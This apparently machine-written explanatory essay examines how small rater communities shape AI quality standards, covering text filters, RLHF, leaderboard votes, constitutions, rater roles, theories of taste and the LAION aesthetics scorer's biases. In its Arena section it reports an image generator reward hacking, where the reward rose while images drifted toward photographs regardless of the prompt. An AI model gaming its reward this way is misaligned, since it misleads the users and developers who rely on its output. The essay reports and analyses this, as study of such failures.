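# Who defines quality when communities shape AI models

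## How a community's judgements get into an AI model

Developers of AI models rely on human judgement to settle what counts as good writing, a good picture or a good answer, and often only a few people do the judging. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit that builds free datasets for AI research, trained a small program to predict how much people would like a picture. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) that the scores used to train it came from members of an online photography contest, 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers. LAION's founder Schuhmann reported in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) that the 600 million pictures the program rated 5 or higher out of 10 were then used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that millions of people came to use.

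Hardly any of those millions took part in the scoring, and most had no reason to know it happened. This arrangement is ordinary. A developer who wants good output needs some measure of quality, and because no formula supplies one, the developer relies on raters. A rater here is anyone whose scores, votes or comparisons help to train or rank a model, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. Raters' judgements enter at several points between the raw data and the finished product, and the point at which they enter matters a good deal.

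### Choosing what the model learns from

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Much of the web is spam and other low-quality text, so developers apply a quality filter, a rule or small model that selects which documents are good enough to train on. Building the filter requires a standard for what counts as good.

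One influential text filter comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how DCLM's makers trained a lightweight classifier to distinguish two sets of text. The set of good examples combines synthetic instructions and answers with questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each paired with the answer that the forum's members voted highest. The other set is a random sample of web pages. The classifier scores any document by its resemblance to the good examples, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring documents.

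Reddit users upvoted explanations they liked on one forum, and the filter applied their preferences to the whole web. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined which sites the filter favours and found physics forums, the mathematics and programming boards of Stack Exchange, Reddit itself and the technology site Slashdot near the top. The words that most raised a document's score included "Why", "Question:" and "Answer:". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at the documents with the most extreme scores and concluded that the classifier may have learned to class news articles, and other text outside the question-and-answer format, as low quality. The forum's users had not voted against newspapers, and their votes are not the only source of the bias, since the synthetic half of the positive training examples has the same format.

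Developers have since begun to replace the DCLM filter with their own classifiers, though they still measure new ones against it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a classifier whose examples of good text came from the same two sources as the DCLM filter's, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. The developers used it to sort eight trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the DCLM filter as the baseline for its own classifier, which was 1.35 times as efficient in its use of computing power.

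### Comparing answers

After pre-training, a model reproduces whatever patterns its data held, harmful ones included. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method whose roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control Lambert traces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

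1. Raters see several outputs from the model and rank them by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. Where several raters have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
3. From these verdicts the developer trains a reward model, a second model that can score any output, including outputs that no rater ever saw.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

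In the third step, the raters' judgements begin to apply to cases they haven't seen. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each option one strength score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between the scores. Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predictions to the raters' choices as closely as possible. This produces a single scale, even when two groups of raters want different things from an answer. Some information is lost before training starts. In Anthropic's early work on its chatbot Claude, raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the reward model received only a win or loss.

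Professional workers supply these comparisons for the most popular chatbots. Developers hire them through data vendors, and a small contract might cost half a million dollars and run for six weeks. The workers follow long written instructions, so their comparisons partly reflect the developer's taste. According to Coyne, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences", and in hiring they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

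Ordinary users also rate outputs, often without thinking of it as rating. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and other services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for every request and trains on the one the user picks. Outsiders can check very little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data together with their methods for collecting it.

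### Voting on a leaderboard

Public leaderboards were meant to rank models, not to train them. On Arena, the best known, visitors see outputs from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But a high rank is valuable, so developers have a strong reason to find out what voters like.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Arena researchers Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes that visitors to Arena had cast between April 2025 and June 2026. They used it, along with automatic checks that each picture contained what the prompt asked for, to train two existing image generators further. When the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, an AI judge preferred the retrained version of one generator, FLUX.2-dev, to the original 54% of the time. With the full set of votes, the figure rose to 64%.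 The final version gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, which on the usual Elo scale amounts to winning about 60% of votes against the original. Because Arena's voters supplied both the training data and the leaderboard votes, this gain is good evidence that the model pleases people who vote on Arena, but much weaker evidence that it pleases anyone else.

Votes alone were a poor guide to quality. When the team trained FLUX.2-dev on only the votes-based reward, the reward kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. Even with the extra checks, a drift towards photographs was a recurring problem in a review of 205 failures. For example, a prompt that asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow produced a picture that looked like a photo. Ban and colleagues class this as reward hacking, in which the generator scores well without doing what the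 user wanted, and they added a detector that cancels the reward in such cases. Voters may really favour photographs, or the reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference.

### Writing the standard down

A developer can also write the standard down as a constitution, a list of principles that a model is trained or instructed to follow. In Anthropic's original method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using one principle after another. An AI model then picks which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these choices replace human comparisons in RLHF.

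Very few people need to be involved in writing a constitution. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, names five people as authors, two of them as leads, alongside "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks outside reviewers for their feedback. Its preface states that the content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A sentence in such a document can affect any conversation where its subject comes up, so each author has more influence than any individual rater. But anyone can read and dispute a published constitution, unlike a vote count inside a filter. The principles also don't have to come from company staff. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks them.

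### Adapting an open model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then train the model further, so a community can shape it without asking the developer. Hobbyists often do this by adding a small adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged.

A community may not need to rate anything on purpose. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, start from the posts that a community already accepts, judging by upvotes, replies and reposts. Their method turns each post into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. Given a new message, it finds the most similar earlier conversations and measures how densely the accepted replies cluster around each candidate reply. It treats the candidate in the denser area as the preferred one, and training uses these pairs instead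 of human comparisons. On seven Reddit forums, the method picked the reply that members had voted higher in 57% to 72% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, and a reward model with access to real preference labels managed 65% to 80%.

Gerard and Volkova then adapted a small open model to eating-disorder support groups and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict. AI judges, which the researchers had checked against human experts, preferred the adapted model to an unadapted one in 72% to 81% of comparisons. The "community" in this method is whoever posts and stays. Silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to the signal, as Gerard and Volkova acknowledge, though the model may still affect them. An adapted model otherwise reaches only those who choose to run it, so this is the shortest of the routes, at least until a larger service adopts the model.

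### When AI does the rating

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI model's verdict costs less than a cent. As a result, AI judges now do much of the rating in both training and testing. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though, and Lambert expects that AI feedback will never replace it entirely. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have a lot of noise and little bias, and AI ratings the reverse, which means an AI judge tends to lean the same way every time.

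Some of that lean comes from earlier raters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, began with pairs of answers that human annotators had checked under a strict protocol. When an AI judge had to rule on a new pair, the system showed it similar pairs from the checked set as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs. Two reward models, one trained only on the human-checked pairs, then helped sift tens of millions more with no human involvement. The team trained its final models on 26 million pairs. One annotator's judgement of one pair can therefore help decide many others that no person has read.

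Other teams reuse people's reasons as well as their verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns people's written critiques into general criteria and applies them to data that record only which answer won. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that LLM judges that learn from human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies.

### Communities, crowds and the public

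The groups in these examples are of different kinds. The members of Explain Like I'm Five form a community because they share a pastime, know they belong, and have a common idea of what a good answer looks like. Arena's voters are a crowd, strangers who happen to visit the same page. The public is everyone whom a model's output reaches, including people who have never opened a chatbot but read text that one wrote. Even a large crowd differs from the public, since Arena's five million votes all come from people who went to a website to compare AI models.

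A community's taste can also be narrow or fringe, and a fringe taste is more worrying. According to Taylor and colleagues, the documentation for one set of the picture scores behind Stable Diffusion warns that its volunteers lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. This taste is narrow because few kinds of people share it, but hardly anyone would be upset by the pictures. A fringe taste is one that most people outside the group would reject if they saw it in use. For example, if members of a forum praised each other for extreme fasting, a model trained on their upvotes might encourage it in a stranger who asked about losing weight. Gerard and Volkova warn that their method copies a community's harmful norms along with the rest, because the training does not distinguish between them.

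Either kind of taste does less harm among people who share it, or who at least know whose it is, than among outsiders who don't notice it. Someone who asks for a storybook drawing and gets a photograph sees only a disappointing picture. They can hardly object to a community's standard if they don't know that its votes may have influenced the result.

The way developers combine judgements can also be a problem, even if the raters are a perfect sample of the public. Suppose 60 in every 100 raters consistently prefer brisk answers and 40 prefer gentle ones. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict on each prompt will train the reward model on data in which the brisk answer always wins and the minority's judgements have no effect.

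## What raters measure when they judge quality

When 100 raters split 60 to 40 and a developer keeps only the majority verdict, whether the loss of the other 40 matters depends on what the raters were judging. If they were judging whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, one side is mistaken. It is probably the smaller side if the raters know some medicine, so the developer loses little by dropping it. If the question was whether people in a certain town find a joke offensive, the answer is that four in ten do, and a developer who records only the majority verdict misrepresents the town's opinion. If the question was which of two pictures each rater likes better, all 100 answered correctly, because each reported their own preference.

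A rater may be judging whether an answer is factually correct, whether it meets a community's standard, or whether they like it. All three judgments appear in the data as a click on one option, and a developer can fit a reward model to any of them. Many rating instructions also mix them. Coyne points out that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness is a matter of fact, while the right length depends largely on the reader.

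### Three jobs for a rater

Developers rarely specify what they want raters to do, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. In the first, extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A good rater predicts what the designers would say. Because that is the whole task, designers can overrule any verdict they dislike.

Raters can also supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. A designer who disagrees with them then has a reason to think again, because the raters may know something the designer doesn't.

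The third role is authority. Raters settle a question because of who they are, as a small legislature would, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they think the raters chose badly. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. The raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to follow them. Even then, it is unclear whether they would be entitled to decide for outsiders.

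Each role calls for a different way of running the ratings:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the raters | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' answers, or with other raters' | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
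| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Use neither check | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither check | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Agreement among raters is a useful check when there is one right answer. It misleads when a developer wants to learn the views of a divided community, because high agreement may only mean that the developer hired similar people.

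Taking the majority vote on a factual question also has a mathematical justification. If 11 raters each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. This reasoning applies only when the question has a right answer. If 70% of a community finds a word acceptable, asking more members will only confirm that percentage.

Coyne would match the rater's role to the question. Experts should check a dose, and a community's members should judge whether repeating a slur from a song is offensive. The designers may choose between an excited and a neutral tone, perhaps after finding out what customers like. Coyne's hardest example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne gives the decision to raters with authority, arguing that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic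 legitimacy. One could object that refusing to state a matter of public record is a failure of accuracy, and that a vote is the wrong way to settle it. The person who sorts questions into types therefore already has considerable influence over the result.

### Mixtures that defeat themselves

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT in 2022, it looked for candidates who agreed with the designers on at least 75% of comparisons. This was a soft rule, so low agreement counted against a candidate but didn't automatically exclude them. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates would agree with the designers on 85% of comparisons, while the other 20, who come from a community with different views about what is offensive, would agree on 60%. Applied strictly, the rule would keep all of the first group and none of the second. A developer who wants raters to extend its own judgement would lose nothing, but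 one who wants to know what the public finds offensive would lose the people whose answers would have been most informative.

Coyne finds signs of the second aim in the same project. The researchers asked candidates to assess how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked. They also told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whose understanding of those words to apply. One rater might follow company policy, another a personal view, and a third a guess about the public. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects it partly explains why raters so often disagree.

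That year, Anthropic's researchers instead let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But they also discussed hard cases with raters in a chat channel, which made the raters' judgement less independent of the researchers' own. Coyne treats this as a minor and perhaps unavoidable inconsistency.

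Coyne thinks extension and authority cannot be combined, because raters have no independent authority if the developer picks them for agreeing and overrules them when they disagree. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since they aim at different targets, unless the designer wants to follow the experts or the community. In that case, the designer should choose raters for their knowledge. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were picked at random.

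Giving raters a different role from the one a developer advertises can also hide who is responsible. If a company announces that representative raters set its policy on harmful content, but has dropped the raters who disagreed with its staff, it appears to share the blame for decisions it made itself.

Coyne's remedy is to rate each quality separately, with its own raters and instructions. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. A single overall rating also depends on such a weighting, but nobody has had to state or defend it.

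### Whether some people are better judges of taste

Coyne holds that questions of style have no correct answer. An older view is that some people are still better judges of style than others. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, even though he started from the idea that beauty is a feeling in the observer and not a property of the object, which seems to make all tastes equally good.

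Hume argued that some people notice more than others. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same cask. One notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and found to contain a key on a leather thong. Hume thought a good critic needs this delicate perception, along with good sense, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He defined the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of such critics.

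Hume did not expect qualified critics to agree on everything. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle such differences. His theory excludes verdicts that come from inattention, inexperience or bias, and treats the rest as preferences. In Coyne's terms, qualified critics provide evidence about which works can please people who perceive them properly.

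The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a long-standing objection that Hume's account of good art is circular, because good art is whatever good critics endorse and good critics are those who endorse good art. Hume answered that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact. That avoids the circle, but someone still has to judge whether a critic's perception is delicate enough, or whether the critic has made the right comparisons. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, defends Hume by arguing that he could identify good art without relying on the critics' verdict. Hume also appealed to the test of time, pointing out that readers in Paris and London still admired Homer after two thousand years.

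The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described taste as a "sense of one's place" that guides people towards the goods and habits that suit their social position. In *Distinction*, he used French data from the 1960s and 1970s to study how social class relates to lifestyle (Weininger, 2009). He doubted that training helps people perceive the same beauty more sharply. If he is right, Hume's requirements favour people with the money and schooling to practise and compare, who then mistake the tastes of their class for good judgement.

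Feminist philosophers make a related criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Aesthetics* (2004), they have generally concluded that philosophy's neutral-sounding concepts are shaped by gender. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) quotes the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argued that the preferences of "people who were already culturally accredited" became the standard for everyone else. Hume gave some support to this criticism when he wrote that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

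The Impressionists are a good test of both accounts. In 1874 Monet, Renoir, Degas, Morisot and others held their own exhibition in Paris, after the jury of the Salon, the official exhibition, had rejected many of their paintings. Several critics mocked the show. When the painter Gustave Caillebotte died in 1894, he left his collection of their work to the French state, which accepted only part of it. Today the Impressionists' paintings are among the most admired in the world.

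The Salon's jurors had plenty of practice and had compared thousands of paintings. A follower of Hume can say that they were prejudiced in favour of smooth finish and grand subjects, and that the mistake was corrected over time. This may be true, but it would have been hard to establish in 1874, since much of the evidence for the prejudice is the painters' later success. Bourdieu's account explains the jury more easily, because the jurors owed their position to the academic style that the newcomers ignored. It can also explain the reversal, since dealers, collectors and museums with standing of their own took up the new paintings. It explains less well why these painters became famous when most of the others whom the Salon rejected did not, which Hume would attribute to their work being better.

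A developer choosing raters can't wait to see which tastes last, and neither could someone judging paintings in 1874. Impressionism was then a fringe taste, and visitors to the Salon might well have voted to reject it, as the jury did. A quality filter based on either verdict would have kept the paintings out of the training data. The example shows that the judgement of experts, or of a majority, at one moment is weak evidence about what people will later value. It doesn't show that rejected tastes deserve more weight in general, since most of them never find wider favour.

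### How well an average fits one person

Goree and colleagues tested the philosophical dispute on photographs that already had average beauty scores from online workers. They showed 165 people in the United States 100 pairs each and asked which picture they enjoyed more, or whether they had no preference. The old scores predicted about 43% of the choices, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three outcomes. The wording may explain part of the mismatch, because the earlier raters had judged a photo's "aesthetic" rather than their own enjoyment.

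Accuracy ranged from 29% to 58% across the 165 participants. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the scores represent some people's tastes much better than others', because each participant's figure is based on only 80 pairs, and chance alone would produce nearly the same range. When the researchers adjusted a model to each person using 20 of their choices, average accuracy stayed about the same but the spread between people doubled, which is harder to attribute to chance. So personalisation improved the predictions for some people and made them worse for others.

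Age, gender, race, education and first language did not significantly predict who disagreed with the old scores. This is weak evidence against Bourdieu, because most participants came from one university's mailing list and so probably differed less in social position than the public does. The content of the pictures mattered more. People's choices tended to match the old scores when a pair included a bear or a butterfly, and to differ from them when it included a rifle or a military uniform.

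### Ratings with no preference behind them

This assumes that each rater has a preference to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people who answer the same survey question months apart often give unrelated answers, because they had no opinion and made one up to be polite. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two collections of ratings. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 100 points.

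The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In 44 of the PRISM cases the two items were identical, down to the chatbot's answer. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause:

- In 25 cases the rater probably had no preference at all. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
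- In 14 cases the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive.
- In four cases the rater had probably misread the item or misunderstood the task.
- In one case the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

These are proportions of the contradictions, not of all ratings, and the researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of each one. Still, the greeting and the political question call for different handling by a developer, who can safely discard scores for the greeting. On the political question, the rater weighed real considerations, and the answer depended on which ones came to mind.

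Wording also affected ratings. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100, and a more technically phrased version a 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many raters as random errors would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases.

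The stricter verdicts are not necessarily right. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, whether or not they have thought about it. Consistency checks also don't detect when raters interpret the question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" will both pass, though they are measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this second limit. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers, the usual task in RLHF, is sometimes easier than scoring an abstract quality.

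The researchers report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain it. They also report that demographic and psychological traits explained little of it, so a developer can't solve the problem just by hiring different kinds of people. Showing raters a few items twice would at least reveal which questions they answer consistently.

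### Quality as what a maintainer would accept

Software offers a case where the judges are known and have time to think. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge into its code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark on their judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what they would require before merging a change. Some criteria are blockers, and a model that fails one scores zero. The rest, such as readability, add to the score according to their weight.

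One task is to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the change fails a blocker because if a programmer later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

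This code would pass a test of whether the program works today, so the maintainer is applying a community's standard. But the maintainer can also give a reason that other programmers can check, much as the onlookers could check the wine by emptying the cask. Lu and colleagues describe a safeguard against merely personal standards. Whoever writes a task must also write a valid solution that differs from the intended one, and if that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid.

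The newer version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more weight on unstated requirements that a programmer should infer, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks were also larger, so stricter standards only partly explain the lower scores.

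In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding subtle faults in the merged code. The benchmark therefore reflects what maintainers would accept after long scrutiny, which is a stricter standard than they ordinarily apply. Hume similarly advised critics to read an important work more than once.

Maintainers know their own projects and have the authority to refuse changes to them. Elsewhere, their criteria are only evidence of what good code looks like, and some are local conventions that another project might reasonably reject. The headline score combines these conventions with more general criteria, so a model can lose points for code that doesn't work or for working code that breaks a convention.

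## How a small group's taste becomes a filter for training data

People who rate pictures usually give only a number, so others can't check their reasons the way programmers can check a maintainer's explanation for rejecting a change. A developer who trains a quality filter on those numbers uses it to score billions of other pictures without knowing what the raters liked. The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the program that selected training pictures for Stable Diffusion.

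Taylor and colleagues ran the scorer on two large art collections to see what it rates highly. They also used blog posts, code, datasets and an unlisted YouTube video to work out how LAION's founder built the scorer. They found the video by searching LAION's public chat server.

### How the scorer was made

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, first turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The scorer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the totals come as close as possible to the scores that people gave, on a scale from 1 to 10. Those scores came from three places:

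| Source | Pictures | Raters | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography contest site | 255,530, mostly photographs | Members, 2002 to 2012 | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 made by AI | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 from the web | 18 volunteers | 1 |

Most pictures in the two smaller sets were therefore rated only once, by one person, and the 50 most active AI enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings in their set. Random errors by these raters partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pictures, but a taste they share does not.

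In the contests, members voted on how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. The researchers who collected the votes in 2012 found that photographs on negative themes, such as fear, got lower scores. A scorer trained on these votes may have learned to give lower scores to grim subjects, however good the photograph. The researchers also found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. They kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, but LAION's scorer learned only from the averages. In its training data, a photograph that everyone scores 5 has the same score as one that half the voters score 2 and the other half 8.

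Schuhmann, the founder, decided much of the rest by personal taste. Schuhmann reports that some more complex models predicted the raters' scores slightly more accurately, but that a simple one produced the most appealing rankings "in our subjective view". So LAION had models available that matched the raters better than the scorer it chose. In the video, Schuhmann gives "subjective taste" as the reason for including each of the three datasets once. In Coyne's terms, Schuhmann treated the raters as an extension of the designer's judgement and overruled them when the result looked worse.

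Schuhmann was open about how improvised this was. In the video, he invites others to try different models and bigger datasets, and asks for volunteers to redo the data preparation because the original code had gone missing. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor. Buschek and Thorp note in *Models All The Way Down* that LAION also advised against using its main dataset for finished industrial products.

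### What reaches the top

LAION published several collections of pictures, each with a different minimum score. The strictest requires a score of at least 6.5, and researchers often use it to fine-tune image generators. Only 625,000 of the 2.37 billion pictures with English captions qualify, or about one in 3,800.

Taylor and colleagues applied the same cut-off to 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Just 177 passed. That is about one in 1,400, so the museum's collection did better than the web as a whole, but the successes came from a few departments:

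| Department | Images | Reaching 6.5 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 5.40 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 | 5.06 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

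Two Japanese printmakers of the nineteenth century, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

The museum has little modern art, so Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mainly western art from the 1850s to the 1950s. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes tended to score high, while abstract paintings tended to score low. One of 762 Picassos reached the cut-off of 6.5, and none of the 479 works by Dalí or the 107 by Warhol did. By contrast, the cut-off was reached by 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, two far less influential painters of street scenes. Their paintings make up about a sixth of the WikiArt pictures that passed, so part of the apparent preference for cityscapes may be a preference for pictures that look like theirs.

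Impressionism, which the Salon's jury once rejected, now scores very well by an automatic standard, with a slightly higher median than realism. The styles that broke with Impressionism score poorly.

### Whether the scorer prefers western art

Taylor and colleagues describe these results as an "imperial gaze", in which western taste determines what counts as good art. They also raise a simpler explanation, that the scorer rates flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects. The museum's figures give the simpler explanation a good deal of support. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department, which is hard to explain if the scorer rates western art higher. European sculpture and decorative arts had one image out of 37,709 above the cut-off, and arms and armour had none. These departments consist mostly of objects photographed against a plain background.

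The zeros are also less striking than they look, because only about four of the African, American and Oceanian department's images would have passed at the museum's average rate. The department's low median is better evidence, since it reflects all 6,191 images.

Flatness can't fully explain the results, because the museum's drawings and prints are also flat, yet they passed at about a ninth of the rate for Asian art. Style also made a big difference in WikiArt, which consists largely of paintings. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the scorer measures photorealism. That fits the street scenes and the photographs that made up most of its training data, but not the 60 Japanese woodblock prints among the museum's top 177, with their outlines and flat areas of colour. Colour may be part of the explanation, since *ContentV* (2025), a paper on a video generator, reports that the scorer strongly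 prefers high colour contrast, which many drawings lack.

Taylor and colleagues compared how often certain words appeared in the captions of pictures that scored above 6.5 in LAION's own collection with how often they would appear by chance. Of the identity terms they checked, "woman" and "women" were the most over-represented, with 15,706 captions. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented. "Lesbian" appeared in 20 captions and "non-binary" in none.

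The scorer doesn't use the captions, so this doesn't establish that it responds to gender. The captions are hidden text that site owners attach to pictures, and Buschek and Thorp explain that the owners often write it for search engines. The word "woman" may be common in captions for professionally lit fashion and stock photographs, which would score well regardless of the subject's gender. But a generator trained on the filtered data gets a skewed mix of pictures whatever the cause.

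In a more controlled test of skin tone, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026), Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs of faces and left everything else alone. Both changes lowered the scores, and changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered them by a similar amount. This suggests that the scorer penalises tampering with a photograph more than it prefers any skin tone. The same test on AI-generated faces had indicated a strong preference for darker skin, so an audit that used only synthetic pictures would have led to the wrong conclusion. Xu's test covers moderate changes in lightness and, as Xu acknowledges, has no bearing on the findings about captions or art.

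### How a cut-off enlarges a small difference

A scorer with a mild preference can produce a very lopsided dataset. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of realistic landscapes and abstract paintings. The landscapes have a mean score of 5.4 and the abstracts 5.0. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the groups overlap enough that a randomly chosen abstract painting scores higher than a randomly chosen landscape more than a quarter of the time.

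A cut-off score of 6.5 is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for landscapes and 3 above the mean for abstract paintings. If scores follow a bell curve, 1.39% of landscapes and 0.135% of abstract paintings score above the cut-off, so the developer keeps about ten landscapes for every abstract painting.

| Cut-off | Landscapes kept | Abstracts kept | Ratio | Landscapes' share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
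| 5.0 | 79% | 50% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 6.0 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 5.1 | 83% |
| 6.5 | 1.39% | 0.135% | 10.3 | 91% |

The gap in taste is 0.4 points in every row, and only the filter's strictness changes. A developer who raises the cut-off to get better pictures also gives more weight to any other traits the scorer rates highly.

The bell curve is a reasonable assumption. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) scored 39 million large pictures from a cleaned-up version of LAION's dataset, and the scores formed roughly that shape around 5. By LAION's published counts, 12 million pictures score 6 or more, 19 times as many as score 6.5 or more. So if a kind of picture typically scores half a point too low, most of those that should have made the strictest collection could be left out.

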